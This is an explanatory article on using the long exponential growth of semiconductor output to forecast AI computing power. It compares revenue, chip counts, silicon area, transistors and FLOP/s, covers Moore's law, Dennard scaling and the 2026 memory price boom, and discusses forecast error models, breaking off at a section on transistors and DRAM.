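# Exponential growth in semiconductor output as a basis for forecasting computing power

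## What chip output is and what the forecast claims

Semiconductor output is the quantity of chips that the world's factories make in a given period. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the electrical switches that form circuits for memory and arithmetic. World output has grown roughly exponentially for about six decades, multiplying by a similar factor each year. Some forecasters use that record to predict how much computing power will be available for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train and run AI models on chips, so the number and speed of those chips limit what the companies can do.

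The inference runs from the output of all chips to the output of the specialised chips that AI needs, then to the computing power companies have installed in data centres, and finally to the computation one developer uses to train one model.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Production starts with a design, which takes engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google a year or longer. They design the chip for one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as N5, N3 and N2, but the numbers no longer measure a physical length. Processors made on the newest nodes, 5 nm and below, are called advanced logic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data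 on AI.

A chip factory, or fab, works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that usually measure 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the process. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask that works like a stencil, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. Each step treats the whole wafer at once, so trillions of transistors form together. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month.

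Another plant usually cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces, called dies, and tests them. Some fail because of dust, heat or a slightly misaligned layer, and the share that works is called the yield. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM on one base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS and uses it for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that is now used as a unit of measurement.

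In its cost estimates, Epoch AI counts the processor die, packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuit board as part of the chip, but not network switches, cooling, power supply or the building. A packaged chip cannot compute until someone installs it in a server, mounts the server in a rack and connects the rack to electricity. Each AI chip needs about 1,000 watts at full load.

### Five things that "output" can mean

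Newspapers report chip makers' sales revenue, which was $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures cited in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). Revenue is the number of chips sold times their average price, so it can rise even if the number of chips sold does not. *Battle of Exponentials* (Bajikar, 2022), a blog post from the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes revenue as the result of exponential growth in data, which raises the number of chips people buy, and an opposing exponential fall in transistor costs, which lowers the price of each chip.

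Another way to measure output is to count the chips sold, which gives every chip the same weight, whatever it does. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* puts the average price of a semiconductor at roughly $0.75, whereas the H100 cost about $34,000 at release. Cheap parts for cars, chargers and household appliances therefore dominate the count, and the total might barely rise in a year when sales of AI chips tripled.

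Silicon area is the total surface of the wafers that suppliers ship to fabs. SEMI (2026), the industry association that collects these statistics, counted 12,973 million square inches for 2025, or a little over eight square kilometres. Of the five measures, this is the closest to the physical throughput of the factories. It is not affected by prices or by what the fab prints on the silicon.

The number of transistors made is roughly the area of silicon produced times the number of transistors per unit of area. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes a single chip, while the world total also depends on how many chips are made.

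AI forecasters ultimately want a measure of operations per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. Multiplying a chip's speed in FLOP/s by its running time in seconds gives the total work in FLOP. For example, a chip that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A year's output in FLOP/s is the sum of the peak speeds of all the processors made that year. Memory chips add nothing to this sum, though processors need them to work.

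An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose one fab makes all the world's chips, all of one kind. In the first year it processes 1,000 wafers and gets 500 working chips from each. Every chip has 10 billion transistors, runs at 2 trillion FLOP/s and sells for $100. In the second year the fab processes 1,200 wafers on a newer node and makes a larger chip. It gets only 450 working chips from each wafer, but each chip has 15 billion transistors, runs at 4 trillion FLOP/s and sells for $125. The last column of the table gives the growth factor, which is the second-year value divided by the first-year value.

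| Measure | First year | Second year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales revenue | $50 million | $67.5 million | 1.35 |
| Chips sold | 500,000 | 540,000 | 1.08 |
| Silicon area, in wafers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.20 |
| Transistors made | 5,000 trillion | 8,100 trillion | 1.62 |
| Operations per second | 1.00 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 2.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 2.16 |

All five rows describe the same factory in the same twelve months. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.08 and the price of each by 1.25, so revenue grew by 1.08 × 1.25 = 1.35. Speed per chip doubled, so total operations per second grew by 1.08 × 2 = 2.16.

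The gap has recently been wider than this in the real industry. Sales revenue in September 2026 was 146.8% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026), while SEMI (2026) reported that silicon area rose 13.4% in the third quarter. Higher prices account for part of the difference. Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reported that memory makes up nearly four fifths of the revenue growth that the statistics body WSTS expects for 2026, and that WSTS names rising average prices as one of two causes.

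### Growth factors, doubling times, stock and flow

A percentage, a growth factor and a doubling time are three ways to write the same rate. A rise of 150% in a year is a growth factor of 2.5, or 2.5x a year. If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about nine months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) each year, so one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year.

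Small differences in the yearly factor become very large over a decade. If the invented fab kept up its rates, the number of chips it sells per year would double in nine years, while their total operations per second would double in less than eleven months. After ten years, it would sell 2.2 times as many chips as at the start, with about 2,200 times the total computing power.

Chips sold in a period are a flow, and the chips that have accumulated are a stock. The two can grow at different rates even when the data are accurate. If yearly sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, growing 2.5x a year, and no chip wears out, the stock at the end of each year is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 units. The stock grows 3.5x at first, then 2.8x, then 2.6x, and its growth approaches 2.5x a year if sales keep growing at that rate. If sales instead stay at 15.6 units in the fifth year, the stock still grows 1.6x,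 to 41 units. Stock figures alone would therefore show a slowdown in sales late and in a milder form.

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them together requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). It expresses computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, and the choice of number format affects the result. One H100e equals about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon has installed at two campuses for the AI developer Anthropic equal about 870,000 H100e. AI compute, the combined computing power of AI chips, is measured in H100e both as a flow and as a stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e.

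Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) also changes the measured growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in units and doubled in H100e between the second and third quarters of 2026. H100e grew faster because the mix shifted to more powerful models.

These totals are estimates, since most companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI produces them. For Nvidia and AMD, the team starts with reported revenue, allocates it to chip models, divides by an estimated price to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by each model's speed. For example, AMD disclosed that revenue from its MI300 chips had passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. At the $10,000 to $15,000 that the team assumes for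 the main model, the MI300X, $1 billion in revenue corresponds to between 67,000 and 100,000 chips. The team runs many simulations over such ranges and reports the spread of results. It also warns that its AMD figures count chips sold, which may reach a working data centre some time later, so a total based on sales somewhat exceeds the computing power available for use.

### The argument in four premises

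Forecasters have good reason to start from chips, which are physical goods with prices, factories and customs records and so are far easier to count than ideas or skill. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also calls the total quantity of AI chips and its growth a key factor in the field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models. But the record of AI chip sales is short and uneven. In Epoch AI's series, quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year afterwards. Over five years, the higher rate would multiply quarterly additions by nearly 7,800 and the lower one by about 98. A series that covers six decades seems likely to give a steadier growth rate.

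Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, made a famous forecast this way in 1965. He plotted the number of components on a chip from 1959 onwards on a logarithmic scale, found a nearly straight line, and extended it ten years, from 64 components to about 65,000. The forecast came true, and in 1975 he lengthened the predicted doubling time from one year to two.

The argument from chip output requires a longer inference than Moore's because it goes from one quantity, chip output, to another, computing power. Here is each premise as a defender would put it.

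1. *Output has grown exponentially, with small deviations.* Recessions and gluts have pushed chip output below its trend and booms have lifted it above, but over six decades a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the record well. The industry has kept to that line through changes of product, from mainframes to personal computers to phones, so the trend does not hang on any one of them.

2. *The causes of growth persist, and they are visible years ahead.* Cheaper computing creates new uses, the new uses bring in revenue, and chip makers spend that revenue on better machines and more fabs. Since a fab takes years to build, much of the capacity for the near future already exists as orders and building sites. SEMI (2025) could therefore forecast silicon area out to 2028, at 15,485 million square inches, and SEMI (2026) expects sales of chip-making equipment to rise from $165.9 billion in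 2026 to $229 billion in 2028.

3. *AI compute follows chip output.* AI chips come off the same kinds of production line as other advanced chips and depend on the same suppliers. The AI compute sold in a year equals the wafers that fabs process, times the share of them that goes to AI chips, times the working chips per wafer, times the FLOP/s per chip. If the last three quantities each move along a steady trend, a forecast of wafers becomes a forecast of AI compute.

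4. *Training compute follows AI compute.* Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends on training one model: the number of chips, times the FLOP/s that each one achieves in practice, times the duration in seconds. No developer can use chips that nobody has made, and competition pushes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to use as many as they can get. IAPS cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips and about 27% to better ones, with longer training runs supplying the remaining third. The sites have grown as well: by Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

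Given all four, a forecaster can extend the line for chip output, apply the trends that connect it to AI chips and to training runs, and estimate the size of the largest training run in some future year. The defender also claims that because the deviations in the long record are small, the error in the final figure should be small.

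## Six decades of chip output, measure by measure

Different measures of chip output have grown at very different rates. The area of silicon that suppliers ship to fabs has grown by about 3.5% a year since 2000, while the number of transistors that fabs make each year grew by nearly 60% a year between 2002 and 2014. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies output by 1.4 and the second by about 100, so anyone extending the trend in chip output has to choose a measure first.

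### Moore's law and its versions

Gordon Moore made his 1965 forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a paper mainly about cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of packaging and testing over more of them, so each component costs less. Beyond some point, chips are so crowded that defects ruin too many of them, and the cost of each working component rises again. Moore estimated that components were cheapest at about 50 per chip in 1965, and he expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

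In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore attributed the growth to three causes: larger chips, finer patterns, and layouts that wasted less space. He thought engineers had nearly used up the gains from layout, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980. An article on the end of Moore's law in the magazine Asterisk dates the two-year figure to 1965, but Moore's 1965 paper gave one year. The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, comes from the Intel executive David House. He was describing computer performance, which improved because transistors became faster as well as more numerous.

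Transistor counts per chip have stayed close to the 1975 version of Moore's law. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, which is growth of 1.41x a year for 51 years, or a doubling every 24 months. But the H100 is also much larger, at 814 square millimetres compared with about 12. The number of transistors per square millimetre grew only 1.29x a year, doubling every 32 months. The difference matters for world output because a larger chip holds more transistors but also takes up more of the wafer, so making chips larger doesn't increase the number of transistors a fab gets from each wafer.

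### The world totals

No agency counts the world's transistors, so the totals are industry estimates. In *No Exponential Is Forever* (2003), Moore charted the number of transistors shipped per year, which grew from about 10<sup>9</sup> in 1968 to about 10<sup>18</sup> in 2002, or 1.84x a year. Dan Hutcheson, a semiconductor market analyst, estimated in *Transistor Production Has Reached Astronomical Scales* (2015) that fabs made 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> transistors in 2014. Compared with Moore's figure for 2002, that is growth of 1.58x a year.

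Hutcheson also wrote that the industry made more transistors in 2014 than in all the years before 2011, which allows a rough check. If output grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the total made through 2010 equals the output of 2014 divided by *g*³(*g* − 1). For 2014's output to exceed that total, *g* must be at least 1.38, and 1.58 is well above that.

The level of output is much less certain than its growth rate. In 2014, Jim Handy, another analyst, put the number of transistors ever made at about 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup>, roughly four times what Hutcheson's estimate implies. A fourfold error spread over the 46 years from 1968 to 2014 changes the growth rate by only about 3% a year. In 2018, the Computer History Museum published a total of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. If it used the same method as Handy, the total still grew about 1.45x a year between 2014 and 2018.

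Silicon area is easier to count, because a handful of suppliers make nearly all the wafers and report to SEMI. They shipped 5,551 million square inches in 2000 and 12,973 million in 2025, an increase of about 3.5% a year.

The standard series for sales comes from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), to which chip makers report their revenue each month, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) publishes the same data. Sales were $50.5 billion in 1990 and $204.4 billion in 2000, and WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives $795.6 billion for 2025. Sales grew 1.15x a year in the 1990s but only 1.06x a year over the following 25 years, so the claim that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the long record is false for revenue, at least since 1990. A forecaster in 2000 who extended the rate of the 1990s would have predicted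 sales of about $6.7 trillion for 2025, more than eight times the actual figure.

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, comes closest to measuring what AI forecasters want. It estimates how many computing devices of each kind the world had between 1986 and 2007, and multiplies each number by the speed of the device. General-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year and reached 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions per second in 2007. Pocket calculators supplied 41% of the total in 1986, but by 2007 personal computers supplied about two thirds and video game consoles a quarter. The total is a stock of installed machines and is measured in instructions, which are not the same as FLOP, so it cannot be joined directly to the modern series in H100e.

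| Measure | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip at lowest cost (Moore, 1965) | to 1965 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Transistors per chip, 4004 to H100 | 1971–2022 | 1.41 | 24 months |
| Transistors per square millimetre, 4004 to H100 | 1971–2022 | 1.29 | 32 months |
| Transistors made (Moore, 2003) | 1968–2002 | 1.84 | 14 months |
| Transistors made (Moore, 2003; Hutcheson) | 2002–2014 | 1.58 | 18 months |
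| General-purpose computing capacity (Hilbert and López) | 1986–2007 | 1.58 | 18 months |
| Sales (WSTS) | 1990–2000 | 1.15 | 5 years |
| Sales (WSTS) | 2000–2025 | 1.06 | 13 years |
| Silicon area (SEMI) | 2000–2025 | 1.035 | 20 years |

### Why transistors outgrew silicon

Most of the growth in transistors came from density, the number per unit of area. Between 2002 and 2014 the area shipped rose by a factor of 2.2, from 4,681 to 10,098 million square inches, while the number of transistors rose by a factor of 250. Average density must therefore have risen by a factor of about 116, or 1.49x a year.

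If engineers shrink a transistor's length and width to 0.7 of their previous size, it takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the old area, so the same wafer holds about twice as many.

Density grew faster across the industry than the comparison of the 4004 with the H100 suggests, probably because of memory. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and storage drives, needs about one transistor per cell, in a very regular grid. As flash took up a growing share of the world's wafers, average density rose even where processors improved more slowly. Flash makers later began stacking cells in layers, and according to Asterisk, each new release added 30% to 50% more layers. Stacking can keep raising transistor counts after transistors stop shrinking, but the added transistors store data rather than perform arithmetic.

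Transistors can shrink only so far. A 2023 Asterisk article cites a 2015 estimate that random heat would switch a silicon transistor on and off if its gate, the part that controls the current, were shorter than 4 to 5 nm. The article predicted that the industry would reach that length by 2030, and quoted Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's technology roadmap, as expecting optical printing to reach its limits around 2029. These limits are further off than the names of current nodes suggest, because transistors on a "3 nm" node have gates several times longer than 3 nm.

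### Four downturns

Since 2000, chip sales have fallen most notably in 2001, 2009, 2019 and 2023, though they also fell in other years. Each figure below is the change in annual sales from the year before.

| Year | Sales (WSTS) | Silicon area (SEMI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −29% |
| 2009 | −9% | −18% |
| 2019 | −12% | −7% |
| 2023 | −8% | −14% |

In 2001, after the internet boom, prices and volumes collapsed together, and neither sales nor silicon area exceeded its 2000 level until 2004. In the financial crisis, area fell much further than sales, dropping 6% in 2008 and another 18% in 2009 before rebounding by 40% in 2010. Part of that swing came from stocks of unused wafers. A fab with too many can cut its orders by more than it cuts production, so silicon shipments swing more than chip production.

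The 2019 fall in revenue was mainly due to lower memory prices. Memory revenue dropped by about a third, while revenue from all other chips dropped by less than 2%. Memory is close to a commodity. Makers build capacity when prices are high, the new capacity comes online at the same time, and prices collapse until demand catches up.

Memory also drove the recovery from 2023. For 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast that memory revenue would rise by 76.8% and revenue from logic chips, mostly processors, by 10.7%. Total sales rose by about 20% that year, while silicon area fell by almost 3%. Area had begun to recover by the third quarter, when SEMI (2024) counted 3,214 million square inches, 6.8% more than a year earlier.

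These deviations are large for a series that grows slowly. A fall of 29% undoes ten years of growth at 3.5% a year, but less than five months of growth at 2.5x a year. A slump in the industry also does not carry over to AI chips. In 2023, when sales fell 8% and silicon area fell 14%, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate.

### The end of Dennard scaling

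Until the mid-2000s smaller transistors were also faster, at no cost in heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out the reason in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. Suppose a designer divides every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage it runs on, by the same factor *k*. The smaller transistor switches *k* times as fast. The power it uses is roughly

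*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of times it switches each second. *C* falls to 1/*k*, *V*² falls to 1/*k*² and *f* rises to *k*, so the power falls to 1/*k* × 1/*k*² × *k* = 1/*k*². The transistor's area also falls to 1/*k*². Each square millimetre therefore gives off as much heat as before, although it now holds *k*² times as many transistors and each one runs *k* times as fast. For a typical step between nodes, with *k* at about 1.4, the same silicon could do about 2.7 times as many operations per second.

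The rule failed because designers could not keep lowering the running voltage, which settled near one volt. A lower running voltage calls for a lower threshold, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate, which had become only a few atoms thick.

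With *V* fixed, the same shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 1/*k* × 1 × *k* = 1, so it no longer falls. Since *k*² times as many transistors fit on each square millimetre, the heat per square millimetre doubles at every step. Chip makers avoided this by giving up the increase in *f*. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, had risen from 0.74 MHz in Intel's 4004 to 3.8 GHz in its Pentium 4 of 2004, or 1.30x a year. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version that autumn. Asterisk describes clock speeds as flat since 2004, which is nearly right. An Intel desktop processor from 2024 can reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, an increase of about 2.5% a year.

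Designers have since used the additional transistors to build more parallel processing units. This helped little with software that has to run one step after another. The arithmetic in AI models divides easily into parallel parts, so it lost much less as gains in transistor speed faded. Hilbert and López's series ends in 2007, and most of its 21 years fall in the period when each new node brought faster transistors as well as more of them. Their figure of 58% a year is therefore weak evidence for what the same growth in transistors would deliver now.

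### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component, but a chip can gain transistors for years without each one becoming cheaper. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips, so it falls only while density, adjusted for yield, rises faster than the cost of the wafer. After the 28 nm node, introduced in 2011, fabs had to print the finest layers in two or more exposures, and wafers became much more expensive.

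Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm and then rose to $2.16 on the 3 nm node, on the evidence of the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). The article does not say how many transistors $2.16 buys. An IBS table of estimates for Apple's phone processors contains the same figure, and there it is the cost of a billion transistors at 3 nm and the lowest value in the series:

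| Node | Price of a wafer | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | $5,912 | $4.98 |
| 10 nm | $8,389 | $3.81 |
| 7 nm | $9,965 | $2.65 |
| 5 nm | $12,500 | $2.25 |
| 3 nm | $15,500 | $2.16 |

Wafers became 2.6 times as expensive between 16 nm and 3 nm, but each carried about six times as many working transistors. On these estimates, the cost per transistor kept falling well after 2011, but the decline slowed from 30% between 10 nm and 7 nm to only 4% between 5 nm and 3 nm. Intel also told investors in the mid-2010s that its cost per transistor was still falling, because density was rising faster than the cost of silicon.

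Economists have had a similar argument about prices. The official US producer price index showed processor prices barely falling from the mid-2000s onwards. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed this to the index's method, which tracked the price of each chip model over time. Intel had once cut the price of old models when new ones appeared, but it largely stopped doing so. An index that tracks each model separately then shows no change, even if a new model offers twice the performance for the same money. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used a statistical technique called hedonic regression to estimate the price of performance, and found that it was still falling by more than 40% a year between about 2008 and 2013.

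Kenneth Flamm disagreed in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). Using his own quality-adjusted indexes for Intel processors, he found that prices fell much more slowly after the mid-2000s than before. The results depend heavily on the measure of performance and on the choice of prices, since Intel's list prices differ from retail prices. Processor prices also include Intel's profit margin, so even a perfect index would not show what a transistor costs to make.

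The evidence suggests that transistor costs kept falling after 2011, but much more slowly. A constant budget buys 43% more transistors each year if costs fall 30% a year, but only 4% more if they fall 4% a year. At the slower rate, nearly all further growth in transistor output has to come from higher spending.

### Price and volume in the 2026 boom

I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 15.8% from Q2 to Q3* (2025) put chip sales at $208.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 2.5 times that, and Chen reported that they were 24.1% higher than in the second quarter. Libnanews reported that WSTS's autumn forecast put sales at $1,803 billion for 2026, up 126.6% from 2025, and $2,599 billion for 2027.

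Fabs processed far less than 2.5 times as much silicon. The area shipped was 13.1% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 (SEMI, 2026) and 7.4% higher in the second (SEMI, 2026). In the third quarter it was 3,756 million square inches, according to SEMI, and over the three quarters together it was up 11%. The third-quarter figure is barely above the 3,741 million square inches shipped in the same quarter of 2022, so after four years of AI boom, silicon area had only just passed its previous peak. In October 2025 SEMI did not expect a new annual record until 2028.

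Most of the difference is memory, particularly DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to more than $192 billion a year later (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). That increase of about $150 billion is nearly half of the rise in all chip sales over the same twelve months.

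Higher prices account for nearly all of the growth in DRAM revenue. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue grew 369% in a year, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4% "in the quarter". It is unclear whether the 4% compares with the previous quarter or the previous year. If shipments rose 4% over the year, the average price rose 4.5-fold. If they rose 4% in each of four quarters, or 17% over the year, the price still rose fourfold. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip also rose, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

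Higher prices already accounted for most of the growth in Samsung's DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. Revenue rose 43%, with prices up about 40% and bits shipped up by a low single-digit percentage, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

Forecasts from the research firm Gartner show the same split for the year. In April, Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue to rise by a factor of 2.93, from $216.3 billion in 2025 to $633.3 billion in 2026, and average prices to rise by 125% for DRAM and 234% for flash. Memory prices overall would then rise by a factor between 2.25 and 3.34, so the quantity of memory would change by a factor between 0.88 and 1.30. By August, Gartner (2026) had raised its forecast by another $204 billion for memory and by only $31 billion for all other chips.

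WSTS revised its numbers even faster. In December 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast $975 billion for 2026. The spring forecast was $1,511 billion, and after the second-quarter results, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) recalculated the year's total as $1,655 billion. The December 2026 figure is 1.85 times the December 2025 figure. Nobody can plan, build and equip a fab in twelve months, so unplanned new fabs cannot explain a revision of that size.

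WSTS expects memory revenue to rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, and revenue from all other products to rise from $566 billion to $780 billion. If memory makers ship 15% more in 2026, that memory would sell for about $265 billion at 2025 prices. Total sales would then be $1,044 billion, up 31% instead of the 126.6% that WSTS forecasts. On this assumption, higher memory prices account for roughly three quarters of the forecast increase. The share changes little under other assumptions, from 79% if shipments do not grow to 72% if they grow by 30%.

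The remaining 31% is not a pure measure of volume either, because it includes price changes in other chips. UDN's *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (2026) reports that revenue is expected to grow 55% for logic chips, the category that contains AI processors, compared with 20% for analog chips and about 1% for sensors. Revenue can diverge from volume even for blank wafers. In 2025 the area shipped rose 5.8% while suppliers' revenue fell 1.2%, SEMI reported, so the average price per square inch fell by nearly 7%.

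Revenue can even point a forecast of computing power in the wrong direction. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20% during the memory boom, TechRadar reports, so the industry earned far more while it delivered fewer of the machines that made up most of Hilbert and López's total. Meanwhile, the price of HBM, the memory that AI chips use, was lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even as the price of ordinary DRAM soared, according to Counterpoint figures in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint expected HBM to become much more expensive in 2027.

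Chip revenue is an unreliable proxy for AI computing power. Chip sales grew 2.47x in the year to September 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5x a year, but the match is a coincidence. Sales grew 1.26x in 2025, and in 2023 they shrank while AI compute multiplied. If memory prices fall back as they did in 2019, revenue could drop steeply in a year when fabs make more AI chips than ever.

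## How far ahead a steady trend can be forecast

The case for forecasting from chip output rests on the assumption that small deviations from a long trend lead to small errors in the forecast. Whether they do depends on what happens to output after a bad year. If output returns to its old trend line, a forecaster can extend the line and expect an error of the usual size, whether the target is two years away or twenty. If output continues from its new, lower level, the loss carries over into every later year and the errors add up.

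*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) assumes the second kind of behaviour and tests it on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors and DRAM. It derives a formula for how quickly the error grows with the horizon, the number of years a forecast looks ahead, and checks it against thousands of forecasts made from past data. The model predicts unit cost, such as the price of one transistor, so it applies to output only by analogy.

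### A random walk with drift

The model works with the natural logarithm of cost, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is the log of the cost in year *t*, then

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>t</sub>

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock *n*<sub>t</sub> is a random number with mean zero, and its standard deviation, *K*, measures the technology's volatility. The equation has no term that returns the cost to an earlier trend line, so each shock permanently shifts the series. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

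Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift *μ* as the average of the *m* most recent yearly changes, and *K* as the spread of those changes around the average. They then forecast by adding the estimated drift to the latest cost once for each year ahead. The intermediate costs cancel out when the changes are averaged, so the drift estimate depends only on the first and last costs and the number of years between them.

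At a horizon of *τ* years, the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation) is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term, *τ*, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new shock with variance *K*², so after *τ* years they contribute *τ* × *K*². The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The same error is added in every year of the forecast, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record (*τ* = *m*). In longer forecasts, error in the drift contributes more than future shocks.

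The formula treats each year's shock as independent of the last, but in practice a bad year often makes the next one worse too. Yearly averages can produce this pattern on their own, because a price jump late in one year shows up partly in that year's average and partly in the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction *θ* of each shock return in the following year. The variance becomes *K*² × *B*/(1 + *θ*²), where

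*B* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The bracket containing *θ* is larger than before because a shock now moves the cost twice, by a total of 1 + *θ* times its original size. The −2*θ* corrects for the two ends of the forecast period. The final year's shock has its second effect after the period ends, and the first year includes only the second effect of the previous year's shock. With *θ* at 0.63, the value used in the paper, the variance at long horizons is about 1.9 times as large and the error range on a log scale is about 1.4 times as wide.

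### Testing the formula on past data

The study began with 66 cost records, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost. Many of the remaining 53 are for industrial chemicals, and the others range from beer to DNA sequencing. For each technology, the study made forecasts from every possible past year, fitting the model to six years of data (*m* = 5) and withholding the data from later years. Limiting the horizon to 20 years gave 6,391 forecasts. Each error was divided by the technology's estimated volatility so that errors for beer and transistors could be tested together.

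The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but without the correction for carried-over shocks, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. Setting *θ* to 0.63 made the two agree at nearly every horizon. The authors chose that value to fit the errors, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. When they estimated *θ* separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which their tests rejected. They point out that a single value might have failed to fit all 20 horizons at once. That is a fair defence of the curve's shape, but the size of the correction remains uncertain.

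The 6,391 forecasts are also not independent tests. Forecasts for 1990 made in 1980 and 1981, for example, are affected by most of the same shocks. To account for this, the researchers simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same overlaps and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

At long horizons, costs also tended to be higher than predicted, so progress was somewhat slower than the trend. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the difference could be chance. Beyond that there is evidence of a real bias, but it comes from the few technologies with long enough records.

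### Transistors and DRAM at five and ten years

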